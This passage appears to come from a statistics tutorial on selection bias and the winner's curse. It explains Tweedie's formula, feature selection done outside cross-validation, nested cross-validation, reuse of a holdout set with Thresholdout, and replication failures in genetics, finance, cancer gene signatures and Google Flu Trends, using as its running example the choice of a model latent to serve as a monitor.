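With thousands of candidates, the scores can take the place of a prior. For the latents, the spread of all the scores was enough to estimate the shrinkage factor. Tweedie's formula extends the idea to true values that don't follow a bell curve. Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) examined it as a correction for the largest of many estimates and credited Robbins with first reporting it in 1956. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Estimation on Heterogeneous Data* (2020) cites earlier work by Dyson (1926) and Eddington (1940).

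Let f(x) be the density of measured scores, the smooth curve that a histogram of all the scores would approach with ever more candidates. The formula is

expected true value = x + e² × (slope of ln f at x).

The formula follows from the slope of the density f. The density f(x) is the sum, over all possible true values θ, of the share of candidates with that true value times the height of the error's bell curve at x − θ. As x increases, the height of each bell curve changes at a rate of (θ − x)/e² times its current height. The slope of f is therefore f(x)/e² times the average of θ − x among candidates with score x. Dividing this slope by f(x) gives the slope of ln f, and rearranging gives the formula.

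Where the density falls steeply, many more candidates lie just below x than just above it. A candidate at x is then more likely to be a weaker one that was lucky than a stronger one that was unlucky, so the formula lowers its estimated value. If f is a bell curve with variance s² + e², the slope of ln f is −(x − m)/(s² + e²), and the formula reduces to the ordinary shrinkage factor. If the true values form separate groups, the density has separate humps, and a score at the peak of a hump needs no correction because the slope there is zero.

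This approach is attractive because f describes observable quantities. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, which concerns searches through the genome for variants linked to a trait, contrasts this approach with methods that correct each variant's estimate without using the others. The method it describes needs no prior knowledge of the true effects. Its first step towards estimating ln f is to divide the range of scores into intervals of equal width.

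The formula assumes that the errors follow a bell curve with a known spread. The form above also assumes that this spread is the same for every candidate, which is doubtful for latents that fire at very different rates. Correlated errors don't invalidate the formula, but they can make one sample's histogram wider, narrower or further to one side than f is.

The estimate is least reliable at the top of the range, where the winner is. With 100 texts and 32,768 slightly different latents, only about two scores should exceed 0.75. That is too few to determine the slope of the density there, so the estimate at 0.77 depends on how the analyst extends a curve fitted to the middle of the range, where most scores are. The correct slope lowers the winner's score from 0.77 to 0.56, but a slope that is 20% too shallow lowers it only to 0.60, which nearly doubles the winner's estimated real advantage.

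The lone latent at 0.9 is even harder for the method. The true density has a tiny hump there, and with the smaller error that applies at 0.9, the exact formula would leave the score almost unchanged. But a smooth curve fitted to the other 32,767 scores keeps falling like a bell curve, which pulls the estimate down to about 0.5. An engineer who looked at the histogram would do better, because the chance that any useless latent reaches 0.9 on 100 texts is less than one in a million. Efron calls the wider issue "relevance". A correction estimated from thousands of other candidates is reliable only to the extent that they resemble the winner.

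## When the test data helped to make the choice

Shrinkage and Tweedie's formula correct a winner's score by calculation, which requires assumptions about the errors and the other candidates. Testing the winner on data that was not used to choose it avoids those assumptions. But labelled examples are scarce, and people often unknowingly test on data that influenced the choice.

### Selecting first and cross-validating afterwards

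Cross-validation tests a classifier without permanently setting aside any data. The analyst divides the examples into, say, ten equal parts called folds, trains the classifier on nine of them and measures its error on the tenth. The analyst repeats this until each fold has been the test fold once, then averages the ten errors to get the cross-validated error. No example is in both the training data and the test data at the same time, so the result looks like a test on fresh data.

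The most common mistake is to choose the features before making the folds. Suppose an engineer scores 32,768 useless latents on 100 labelled texts and keeps the best one, which has an AUROC of 0.74. The engineer then divides the same 100 texts into ten folds, trains a classifier that uses this latent on nine folds, and tests it on the tenth. The labels of the test fold have already helped to pick the latent. Each fold is a random part of the data on which the latent scored well by chance, so its AUROCs on the ten folds will also average about 0.74. Cross-validation can still reveal a badly placed threshold in this case, but it can't reveal that the latent is useless.

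The bias can be larger when the analyst keeps many features. In *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman simulated 50 samples in two equal-sized classes, with 5,000 predictors unrelated to the class. They used all 50 samples to pick the 100 predictors most correlated with the class, then cross-validated a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each sample the class of the most similar training sample. The true error rate was 50%, but the cross-validated error averaged 3% over 50 simulations.

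A short calculation shows how useless predictors can do so well. If we code the two classes as +1 and −1 and scale each predictor to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the correlation between a predictor and the class is the average of their product over the 50 samples. For a useless predictor, this average has a standard error of 1/√50. The top 100 of 5,000 such predictors lie on average about 2.7 standard errors from zero, which is a correlation of 0.38.

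That 0.38 is an average over all 50 samples, including those in the test fold, so even on the test samples each selected predictor is shifted towards the correct class by about 0.38 standard deviations. If the 100 predictors vote, their shifts add up to 38, while the random variation in the sum is only √100 = 10, so the vote is right almost every time. The nearest-neighbour rule is cruder and still makes a few mistakes. On a new sample the predictors have no shift towards the correct class, and the vote is right only about half the time.

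More generally, suppose k useless predictors have correlations that average z standard errors from zero. On the n samples that helped to select them, a vote of these predictors has an apparent accuracy of about

Φ(z × √(k/n)).

The formula is useful for checking published examples. *K-fold cross-validation*, a page of Stanford course notes, describes a version with 200 people and 1,000 useless genes, of which the analyst keeps 20. It also gives an error of 3%, which seems too low. With z = 2.7, the formula gives an accuracy of Φ(0.84), or an error of about 20%, which is still far below the true 50%.

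*A Case Study*, from an online textbook, describes a real researcher who had 75 samples from each of two classes and about 10,000 predictors, and wanted an accuracy of at least 80%. Cross-validation gave just under 60% at best. The researcher then ranked the predictors with t-tests and kept the top 300. Even if all 10,000 predictors had been useless, a vote of the best 300 would have appeared to sort the 150 samples almost perfectly, since z would be about 2.5 and z × √(300/150) about 3.6.

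### Cancer diagnosis from a few genes

The mistake attracted attention in cancer research, where microarrays let researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample. Some researchers reported that two or three genes were enough to classify tumours with few or no errors. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, reanalyzed two of the data sets behind these reports. One contained 40 colon tumours and 22 normal tissues, and the other 72 samples of two types of leukemia.

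In an earlier study, Xiong and colleagues chose genes using all the samples, then randomly divided the samples into training and test sets 200 times. The labels in the test sets had therefore already influenced the choice of genes, even though the test sets were visibly separate from the training sets.

Ambroise and McLachlan used the same kind of classifier, Fisher's linear discriminant, which classifies a tissue by a weighted sum of its gene readings. They added genes one at a time and calculated the error in two ways. For the uncorrected error, they chose the genes using all the samples and then cross-validated. For the corrected error, they chose the genes again from scratch each time they set a fold aside, using only the remaining samples.

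| Data | Genes | Error with selection outside the loop | Error with selection inside the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon, 62 samples | 2,000 | 6.5% | about 15% |
| Leukemia, 72 samples | 7,129 | 0% | about 5% |
| Colon with shuffled labels | 2,000 | near 0% | 40–45% |

The corrected error rates are still much better than chance, because the genes did carry information about both diseases. But the colon classifier's corrected error rate was more than twice the uncorrected one. Even the corrected rates are probably slightly too low, because Ambroise and McLachlan first used all the samples to cut each data set to 400 genes. They did this to save computing time and chose to ignore the small bias it caused.

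For the last row of the table, they shuffled the colon labels 20 times and used a different classifier, a support vector machine, with 128 selected genes. The uncorrected error was close to zero even though shuffling had made the genes useless for predicting the labels. The corrected error of 40–45% is about right. Because the classes are unequal, a rule that guesses "tumour" and "normal" in the proportions found in the data would be wrong 46% of the time rather than 50%.

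When Ambroise and McLachlan deleted six colon tissues whose class was in doubt, the estimated selection bias almost vanished. This did not reassure them, because removing the samples that are hard to classify should bring the error close to zero whichever genes the classifier uses.

### Nested cross-validation

The engineer can fix this by treating selection as part of training. For each test fold, the engineer rescores all 32,768 latents on the other nine folds, picks the best one, trains the classifier, and only then evaluates it on the test fold. Ambroise and McLachlan call this external cross-validation because the folds are made outside the selection process.

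Often there are also settings to choose, such as whether to combine 1, 5, 20 or 100 latents. Nested cross-validation handles these with a second loop inside the first:

1. Set aside one outer fold of 10 texts.
2. Divide the other 90 texts into inner folds, and cross-validate each setting on them, selecting the latents afresh every time.
3. Take the setting with the best inner score, and use it to select latents and train a classifier on all 90 texts.
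4. Score this classifier on the 10 texts set aside.
5. Repeat with every other outer fold, and average the outer scores.

To get the monitor that will go into use, the engineer runs the whole procedure once more on all 100 texts.

The inner score of the chosen setting tends to be too high because the setting was chosen for its high score. Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed that a search over settings can overfit even when the score that guides it is unbiased, because the score is noisy and the search tends to pick settings that happen to suit the sample. In their experiments, the effect was often as large as the differences between learning algorithms, so a researcher who tunes each algorithm and reports the tuned score could rank the algorithms wrongly.

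*Very Important Pool (VIP) genes*, a paper on choosing genes for diagnosis, describes a similar bias that arises when researchers use the training samples to build a series of gene subsets and then use the validation samples to pick the best one. The paper calls this bias less severe than the bias from choosing genes using the entire data set. That makes sense, since a series of subsets usually offers far fewer candidates than a search through thousands of genes.

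The average outer score describes the selection procedure rather than the latent it finally picks, because each outer fold may lead to a different latent. Ambroise and McLachlan noted that when gene selection is repeated, the new set generally shares at most a few genes with the original. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) showed that the issue arises even without selection. They proved that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population rather than the error of the model at hand.

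When the latents' true AUROCs vary slightly around 0.5, the winner chosen with 100 texts has a true AUROC of 0.56 on average. Nested cross-validation would give roughly that figure on average (slightly less, because each selection uses only 90 texts). But only about two-thirds of winners have a true AUROC between 0.53 and 0.59, and you can't tell from the outer score where a given winner lies. The outer score also has a standard error of about 0.06, so you couldn't distinguish 0.56 from chance with one run. Measuring the chosen latent itself requires texts that the procedure never used.

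Nested cross-validation also takes more computing, because it repeats every selection and tuning run many times. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, from the same textbook as *A Case Study*, warns that this can make some searches impractical. It still recommends repeated selection when the data set is small or the classes are very unequal, because a slight change in the data may then produce a different set of features.

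### Preprocessing that never uses the labels

Many statisticians believed that a step could safely use the whole data set if it ignored the labels. Hastie and colleagues give the example of keeping the 1,000 predictors with the highest variance across all 50 samples before starting cross-validation. They argue that this gives the predictors no unfair advantage because it ignores the class labels.

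*On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) shows that such steps can bias the result. In one of its examples, an analyst predicts a number from a category, such as a price from a brand. The analyst groups all categories that occur only once in the whole data set as "rare" and predicts zero for them. Suppose there are 20 equally common categories, 20 training examples and one test example, and the outcome depends only on the category. The test example counts towards its own category, so that category is not rare if at least one training example shares it. A new example's category must occur at least twice among the 21 training and test examples to avoid being rare. If the category values have mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared error is 0.36 on the test example and 0.72 on a new one.

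The bias can go in either direction. When Moscovich and Rosset simulated the high-variance filter followed by linear regression, the measured error was higher than the true error. The filter had picked predictors that varied unusually widely in the sample, including the test examples, which made those examples harder to predict. The bias was close to zero on a set of superconductors whose measurements had very different scales, because the filter picked the same ten predictors in 995 of 1,000 random subsets.

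Preprocessing the whole data set before cross-validation is common. Moscovich and Rosset found 20 papers in *Science* over a year and a half that used cross-validated prediction, and seven of them did this. It is unclear whether it changed any conclusions. The biases in their three main examples disappear as the data set grows, and the loss was small in the one case where they measured the effect on choosing a model. The fix is to estimate every preprocessing step from the training folds alone. An engineer who drops latents that fire on fewer than five of the hundred texts, counting the test texts, is using the kind of filter Moscovich and Rosset criticize.

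### A holdout consulted many times

A holdout can lose its value even when the engineer never trains on it. Suppose someone tests a monitor on the holdout, changes the monitor, tests it again and keeps only the changes that raise the score. After twenty rounds, twenty decisions about the monitor have depended on the holdout's labels. The same thing happens when people rewrite a prompt each time they score it on the same questions.

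In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues distinguish adaptive analysis from testing a fixed list of candidates. If the list is complete before anyone looks at the holdout, it is easy to correct for its length. In an adaptive analysis, each result influences what the analyst tries next, so nobody can write the list down in advance.

One way to measure the leak is to count the answers the analyst could have received. For a classifier fixed beforehand and a holdout of 200 texts, a standard result called Hoeffding's bound limits the chance that the measured accuracy is wrong by 10 points or more to

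2e^(−2 × 0.1² × 200), or about 3.7%.

Now suppose the engineer first gets some yes-or-no answers about the holdout, such as whether a change helped, and uses them to decide which classifier to test. Five answers have 2⁵ = 32 possible sequences, and each could lead to a different classifier. The chance that at least one of these 32 classifiers has a misleading score is at most 32 × 3.7%, which is more than 100% and so guarantees nothing. With 10,000 texts, the bound would stay below 100% for up to 287 answers. This is the worst case, and an ordinary analyst will usually do less harm, but a score to two decimal places reveals more than a yes or no.

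### How Thresholdout protects a holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed Thresholdout, an algorithm that controls the analyst's access to the holdout. The analyst can study the training set freely but can learn about the holdout only by submitting questions to the algorithm. Each question is a function that assigns every example a number between 0 and 1. For instance, if the function assigns 1 to examples a classifier gets right and 0 to those it gets wrong, the average is the classifier's accuracy.

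The algorithm needs a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B. Its random noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero. It works as follows:

1. Add noise of scale 2σ to T, which gives a noisy threshold.
2. When a question arrives, check the budget. If nothing is left, refuse to answer.
3. Otherwise, draw new noise of scale 4σ and add it to the noisy threshold for this question only.
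4. Compute the function's average on the training set and on the holdout.
5. If the two averages differ by no more than the threshold from step 3, return the training average.
6. If they differ by more, return the holdout average plus noise of scale σ. Then reduce the budget by one and draw new noise for the threshold in step 1.

For example, if T = 0.04 and we ignore the noise, the algorithm returns 70% for a classifier that is right on 70% of the training set and 69% of the holdout. The analyst already knew this number and learns only that the holdout accuracy is close to it. For a classifier that is right on 80% of the training set and 55% of the holdout, the algorithm returns about 55% and the budget falls by one.

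The analyst therefore learns very little about the holdout as long as their ideas hold up on it. The noise limits how much any single holdout example can affect the answers, a property called differential privacy. Without the noise in the threshold, an analyst could work out the holdout average by submitting slightly different functions to find exactly where the answer changes. The budget limits how often the analyst gets a number based directly on the holdout.

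Dwork and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, all the answers are probably within a chosen tolerance τ of the truth. This holds until the analyst has asked B questions on which the training average was wrong by more than τ/2. For m questions and a failure probability of β, the holdout must contain at least

constant × (ln(m/β)/τ²) × √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))

examples, or the same expression with B in place of the square root if B is smaller. The number of questions appears only inside a logarithm, so it can be enormous. But the requirement is heavy for small data sets. For 1,000 questions, a tolerance of 0.1, a 5% chance of failure and a budget of 10, the expression comes to about 6,700 times a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. Unless that constant is very small, a team with a few hundred labels cannot rely on the guarantee.

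### An experiment with random labels

Dwork and colleagues tested the algorithm on data without any signal. They generated 20,000 examples, each with a random label and 10,000 random variables, and split the examples equally into a training set and a holdout. The simulated analyst picked variables that were strongly correlated with the label on the training set, and kept only those whose correlation had the same sign on the holdout and exceeded a threshold in both sets. Her classifier then predicted each label by a vote of the chosen variables.

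No classifier can be right more than 50% of the time on such data, but with 500 selected variables, the reported accuracy was over 63% on both the training set and the holdout. Checking each variable on the holdout let chance patterns in the holdout influence the classifier, even though the check looks like a precaution.

The formula for a vote gives the same figure if the threshold is one standard error. About 5% of useless variables, or 500 of the 10,000, would pass in both sets, with correlations averaging 1.53 standard errors. The apparent accuracy is then Φ(1.53 × √(500/10,000)), or 63%. The best of 10,000 unrelated random classifiers would score only about 52% on this holdout, so combining many small chance correlations inflates the score far more than picking the single luckiest classifier does.

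Thresholdout with T = 0.04 prevented the analyst from overfitting to the holdout. The accuracy it reported could still be off by up to 0.04, because it returns the training accuracy whenever that is within 0.04 of the holdout accuracy.

### Why ImageNet and Kaggle held up

Results like these suggest that repeated use may have made the best-known public test sets unreliable. Researchers had compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for most of a decade when Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for it, following the original collection method as closely as they could. Existing classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images.

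The pattern of results suggests that repeated use of the old test set didn't cause that drop. Classifiers that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too, and their lead was larger on the new images. If the later classifiers had just adapted to the old test set, their lead should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, which is a distribution shift rather than selection bias.

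Roelofs and colleagues (2019) looked at more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions. Entrants can see their scores on one part of the test data throughout a competition, while another part, used only once, determines the final ranking. They compared the scores on the two parts and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

One likely reason is the size of the test sets. The ImageNet test set that researchers normally use has 50,000 images, so an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of only 0.19 percentage points. Even for the best of a million unrelated and equally good classifiers, the measured accuracy would be inflated by less than one point. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* likewise says that large data sets greatly reduce the risk of overfitting when selecting features.

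The classifiers also tend to make mistakes on the same images, and these correlated errors reduce the inflation. With a correlation of 0.75, the inflation is half what it would be for classifiers with uncorrelated errors. The people who build the classifiers are also not trying to extract the test labels, and mostly use a score to decide whether to keep a design.

None of this necessarily applies to a search through latents. With 200 labelled texts, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 3.1 points, and the highest accuracy among 32,768 equally good, unrelated candidates would be inflated by about 13 points. Latents can also respond to very different things, so their errors may be much less correlated than those of image classifiers. And a program can check every latent against the holdout in one pass, whereas people submit classifiers one at a time.

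With 200 texts in each set, ten selected latents would be enough for the random-label experiment to reach the same false accuracy of 63%, because the formula depends on k/n. A search through 200 useless latents would yield those ten. If all 32,768 latents were useless and independent, about 1,650 would pass the check on both sets, and their vote would appear almost perfect on the holdout.

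## What happened when chosen predictors met fresh data

Researchers in genetics, finance and medicine have used new data in two ways to check predictors chosen from a large pool. In one test, they leave the chosen predictor unchanged and score it on the new data to measure how much of its predictive value remains. In the other, they repeat the whole selection on the new data to see whether the same candidate ranks first again.

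The two tests can give very different results for the latents from the earlier examples. When the latents differ slightly and an engineer searches them with 1,000 texts, most of the winner's lead is real. But if the engineer repeats the search on another 1,000 texts, the same latent wins less than one time in ten. About 44 of the 32,768 latents have a true AUROC above 0.59, and which of them comes first depends on luck. The new winner is, on average, as good as the old one.

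| Latents | Texts | Winner's measured AUROC | Same latent on fresh texts | Same latent wins again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All useless | 100 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 1 time in 32,768 |
| Slightly different | 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.61 | less than 1 time in 10 |
| One at 0.9, the rest useless | 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 | almost always |

Someone who only wants a working monitor needs just the first test. The second test matters for claims about what the chosen latent means, such as that it is where the model represents deception. If another sample would have led to a different latent, the choice of this one is weak evidence for such a claim, even if it predicts well.

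Analysts often approximate the second test by repeating the selection on random subsets of one data set. This tends to make the choice look more stable than it is, because the subsets usually share many examples and therefore many of the same chance patterns.

### Genetic associations

A genome-wide association study compares people's DNA at a great many places to find variants associated with a disease or a trait such as height. Researchers normally keep every variant that passes a strict significance threshold, so one study can have many winners. They then run a frozen-winner test by measuring those variants in a second group of people.

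*The projack*, a paper on correcting such estimates, gives an example from a psoriasis study. Researchers first tested 480,000 markers in 1,350 patients and 1,400 healthy people, then measured ten of the strongest in 5,000 patients and 5,000 healthy people. They reported odds ratios, which show how the odds of having the disease change with the variant. A ratio of 1 means no link. All ten ratios were closer to 1 in the larger group, though the highest original ratio, 2.78, shrank comparatively little.

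Selecting variants by a threshold inflates the measured effects of borderline variants most. With a million independent tests, the usual threshold is about 5.45 standard errors from zero. A variant whose true effect is 5 standard errors passes about a third of the time, and when it does, its measured effect averages 6.1. A variant whose true effect is 8 standard errors passes nearly every time, and its measured effect averages about 8.0.

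This inflation also makes researchers expect too many successful replications. If the second group is a quarter the size of the first, its standard errors are twice as large. The borderline variant's true effect is then 2.5 standard errors, and its reported effect is 3.05. The variant would reach the 5% significance level about 71% of the time, but researchers relying on the reported effect would expect 86%.

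Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, made this comparison for a whole field. They collected 332 papers on measurable traits. The 100 that gave enough information to use had tried to replicate 1,652 independent loci (places in the genome). For each locus, they estimated the true effect that would, on average, produce the reported effect among variants that pass the threshold. From these estimates, they calculated how many loci should reach the 5% level in the second groups.

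The raw effects predicted 1,498 replications (91%), while the effects corrected for the winner's curse predicted 888 (54%). The actual number was 793 (48%), so the correction removed 87% of the gap between expectation and result. The corrected prediction was only 54% because many of the second groups were too small to detect the corrected effects reliably, so a failure to replicate doesn't make a finding false.

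Palmer and Pe'er traced the remaining gap to two problems. Many papers reported only the maximum sample size, although some variants had data from fewer people, which made the predictions too optimistic. In 13 papers, the second group had a different continental ancestry from the first. A listed variant is often only a marker that people tend to inherit along with the variant that affects the trait. The correlation between the two differs between populations, a form of distribution shift, so a good marker in one population may be a poor one in another.

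In the 39 papers without either problem, the corrected effects predicted 458 replications among 707 loci, and 457 occurred. These papers were only 12% of the original 332, and picking a subset in which the theory fits could itself introduce selection bias. Palmer and Pe'er checked for this by drawing random subsets with similar statistical power, and those rarely improved the fit as much.

*Power, false discovery rate and Winner's Curse in eQTL studies* notes that corrections of this kind can shrink effects too much, particularly in small samples. If that happened here, the prediction of 458 was too low, and the close match could hide some further loss.

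Mouse experiments show how reusing the data from which loci were selected can obscure whether they replicate. *Analysis of independent cohorts of outbred CFW mice reveals novel loci* describes scans for genetic effects on physical and behavioural traits in two separate cohorts. Only 6 of the 32 loci found in the first cohort reached the 5% level in the second, and 7 of the 22 found in the second did so in the first. When the researchers pooled the cohorts, 28 of the first cohort's 32 loci passed. A pooled analysis has more power to detect real effects, but it isn't a fresh test because it includes the data used to select those loci. Palmer and Pe'er criticise human studies for the same reason when they merge the discovery and replication groups before reporting an effect.

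### Stock-market predictors

Financial economists have published many variables that seem to predict which shares will outperform, such as company size or a recent price rise. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 of these predictors from 80 studies. For most predictors, they formed a portfolio that buys the fifth of shares expected to do best and bets against the fifth expected to do worst. If the predictor is useless, this portfolio should earn about zero.

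| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study's sample | 323 months | 0.582% | |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% | 58% |

The last column comes from a regression that compares each predictor's returns with its own earlier returns, so its figures differ slightly from the falls in the simple averages (31% and 55%).

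McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of statistical bias, including selection, because some traders will have heard about a finding before publication, perhaps from a draft, and begun to use it. When traders buy shares that a predictor favours, they push up the price and reduce the return for later buyers. McLean and Pontiff treat the other 32 percentage points as a lower estimate of the effect of publication. By that estimate, publication removed about 43% of the return that remained just before it.

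Several other results suggest that traders were responding. Returns after publication were lower for predictors whose shares were easy to trade. Trading in the affected shares increased, and so did betting against the shares that the predictors ranked lowest. Cheaper trading might have reduced returns on all such strategies over the years, with or without publication, so McLean and Pontiff also measured each predictor's return relative to the average predictor in the same month. They still found a 53% fall after publication.

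Selection may not explain the whole 26%. If a predictor owed part of its return to luck in the original sample, that part should vanish in the first month outside it. But returns in the first 12 months after the sample were about the same as before. They dropped by more than 0.2 percentage points only after that, which looks more like traders gradually discovering the predictors or the market changing. This is weak evidence, because McLean and Pontiff warn that their data are thin when divided this finely.

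Returns also fell the most for the predictors with the highest original returns. A predictor that had earned 0.40 points a month more than the average predictor was estimated to keep only about 0.19 points of that lead between the end of the sample and publication. This resembles a shrinkage factor of 0.47, which selection bias could explain, but traders would also be most eager to copy the strategies with the highest returns, so we can't tell from this pattern which cause was responsible.

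The estimates also changed between versions of the study. A May 2013 draft by McLean and Pontiff covered 82 predictors and estimated that returns were about 10% lower between the end of the original sample and publication, and about 35% lower after publication. The 10% fall was too small to distinguish from zero. Returns fell further after publication in both versions, but the share of the decline due to selection remains uncertain.

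### Gene signatures in cancer

Selecting genes before cross-validation made some early cancer classifiers look almost perfect. A related problem arose with gene signatures, lists of genes whose activity is supposed to predict how a patient's cancer will develop. Hopes for this research were very high. *Microarrays and molecular research* (2005), a comment in *The Lancet*, quotes one inventor of microarrays as aiming for treatments or cures for every human disease by 2050.

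Michiels, Koscielny and Hill (2005), in *Prediction of cancer outcome with microarrays*, reanalyzed seven studies to see how much the results depended on which patients were used to choose the genes. They repeatedly split each study's patients at random into a training set and a validation set, and selected the genes afresh each time. They could then compare the gene lists to see whether the same genes were selected each time, and use the errors on the validation patients to measure how well each list predicted.

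Small changes in the set of training patients could produce very different gene lists. *Funktionelle Genomik und Tumorprognose* (Bischoff, 2005), a German summary of the work, reports that classification was very unreliable in five of the seven studies. Michiels and colleagues concluded that all seven had published overoptimistic results because their validation was inadequate.

The unstable lists alone would not have justified that conclusion. *Analyses and interpretation of whole-genome gene expression from formalin-fixed paraffin-embedded tissue* cites work by Ein-Dor and colleagues on signatures that predicted survival but had very few genes in common. In a breast cancer example it gives, a published list of 51 genes shared only four with the 1,319 genes the researchers had picked from their own data, yet it classified 39 of their 51 samples correctly. Another list shared almost half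 of its 21 genes with theirs and classified about 80% correctly, but with so few samples, that slight improvement means little.

*TP53 mutation status and gene expression profiles are powerful prognostic markers* tests three published gene signatures on breast cancer patients who weren't used to choose them. The researchers could measure only some of the genes on each list, and they grouped patients with a simple clustering method instead of the original scoring rules. Patients in the first signature's high-risk group had 3.7 times the risk of the others. The ratio was 2.2 for the second signature, and both results were statistically significant. The third signature's ratio was 2.0 and narrowly missed significance, but the researchers could measure only 26 of its 70 genes. None of the three added significant information once the analysis included other facts about the patients, so a signature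 can predict outcomes without being useful to a doctor who already has those facts.

*Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy* pooled 1,418 breast cancer samples from eight data sets to study how many patients are needed to produce a stable gene list. It concludes that getting two signatures to share at least half their genes might take thousands of samples, but that 200 to 300 samples were enough for two signatures to agree on the predicted outcome for 90 to 95% of patients.

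A simple model shows why the second goal is much easier. It assumes that the genes' true strengths and the measurement errors both follow bell curves, and that researchers keep the 1% of genes with the highest measured strength. The table compares two samples of equal size. "Strength retained" is the average true strength of the chosen genes as a share of the average for the truly strongest 1%.

| Shrinkage factor | Genes shared by two lists | Strength retained |
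|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 13% | 71% |
| 0.88 | 50% | 94% |

The second row requires about seven times as many patients as the first, because the error variance is inversely proportional to the number of patients. Even in the first row, where the two lists share only about one gene in eight, each list has most of the strength of the best possible list.

The model treats the genes as independent, but the expression levels of real genes often rise and fall together. Two lists that share no genes can therefore measure the same process in the tumour, which makes it even easier for their predictions to agree. For the same reason, a gene's place on a list is weak evidence that this particular gene affects the disease.

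### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends estimated influenza levels in the United States from Google searches. It became a well-known example of a predictor that passed a test on held-out data and later failed. Selection bias from its enormous pool of candidates explains only part of that failure.

In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) estimated the percentage of doctor visits that involved flu-like illness, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published with a delay of one or two weeks. They tested 50 million of the most common search queries separately against 128 weeks of CDC figures in nine regions. They ranked the queries by their average correlation with the figures, then tried adding together different numbers of queries from the top of the list. The top 45 gave the best fit.

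Those 45 queries all seemed related to flu, but 19 of the next 55 did not. These included searches about high school basketball, which rise in winter along with flu. When the team added the 81st query, "oscar nominations", the fit dropped sharply.

If the 128 weeks were independent, the best of 50 million useless queries would have a correlation of only about 0.47 with flu visits in one region. But flu rises and falls over months, so neighbouring weeks largely repeat the same information. If the 128 weeks contained as much information as 20 independent ones, the best useless query would reach about 0.9. Ginsberg and colleagues reduced this danger by looking for queries that matched the figures in all nine regions, which a query is much less likely to do by chance. Queries about winter activities such as basketball could still match, because winter comes to all nine regions at about the same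 time.

The finished model had an average correlation of 0.90 with the CDC figures on the weeks used to build it. The average correlation was 0.97 on 42 later weeks in each region, which the team had not used in any earlier step. Queries that had matched the old figures only by luck would not have matched the later ones so closely.

But the held-out weeks covered little more than another ordinary flu season. A query that tracks winter would keep doing well as long as the data came from ordinary winters, so its success isn't luck in the sense used here. The holdout could measure how much the search through 50 million queries had inflated the score, but it couldn't show whether the chosen queries tracked flu or something that usually accompanies it.

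The difference became important in the spring of 2009, when a new strain of influenza spread outside the usual season. In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) used doctors' reports to check the system's estimate of how far flu-like visits rose above normal during the spring wave. Nationally, the estimated rise was only about 3% of the rise in the reports.

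The flu season had changed, and so had people's searches. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, found that people searched less than expected for complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia. Queries about complications made up 42% of the search volume in the original model. The query "symptoms of flu" still followed the CDC figures closely.

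Google rebuilt the model that September, using data from the first months of the pandemic. The rebuild was close to a repeat of the original selection, but the new model had about 160 queries and shared only 11 with the old one. This isn't a clean test of stability, because Google had also let less common queries into the pool, and most of the CDC figures used to choose the queries were the same as before.

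The new model later made the opposite error. In the 2012/13 season, it estimated a peak of 10.6% of doctor visits, while the CDC reported 6.1%. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in late August 2011. Olson and colleagues suggest that media coverage may have led more people to search. Google had also changed its search engine in those years, for example by suggesting related searches, which can make a query more common even if no more people are ill. Google never published the full list of queries, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

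| Model | R² while building it | R² in later use |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Updated | 0.94 | 0.73 |

These national figures come from Olson and colleagues. R² here is the squared correlation, and "later use" for the original model includes the validation weeks, on which it had done well.

Correlation was also a poor measure of how well the system did its job. In spring 2009, the national estimates hardly left their normal level, but they rose and fell with the doctors' reports, and Olson and colleagues calculated an R² of 0.91 for those weeks. Cook and colleagues used slightly different dates, excluded two weeks of intense media attention, and got a correlation of only 0.29. They still concluded that both models had performed well before and during the pandemic as a whole. Olson and colleagues disagreed, because health officials need to know how large an outbreak is and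 when it begins.

The size of the pool probably contributed to the failure. Among 50 million queries, many will follow flu only under the conditions in the selection set, and ranking by fit cannot separate these from queries that people type because they have flu. The team needed data from weeks when flu and winter did not coincide, or a reason besides fit to trust a query, because more data from ordinary winters would not have helped much.

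### Separating the causes of a drop

A chosen predictor may do worse than expected on fresh data because selection inflated its original score, because the data changed, or because people reacted to the predictor. More than one of these explanations may apply, and testing each requires a separate comparison.

| Cause | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Selection | The frozen winner on the selection set and on fresh data from the same source |
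| Distribution shift | The frozen winner on fresh data from the old source and on data from the new setting, before anyone has reacted to it |
| Reaction to publication | The change in the predictor after publication and the change over the same period in similar predictors that nobody has published |

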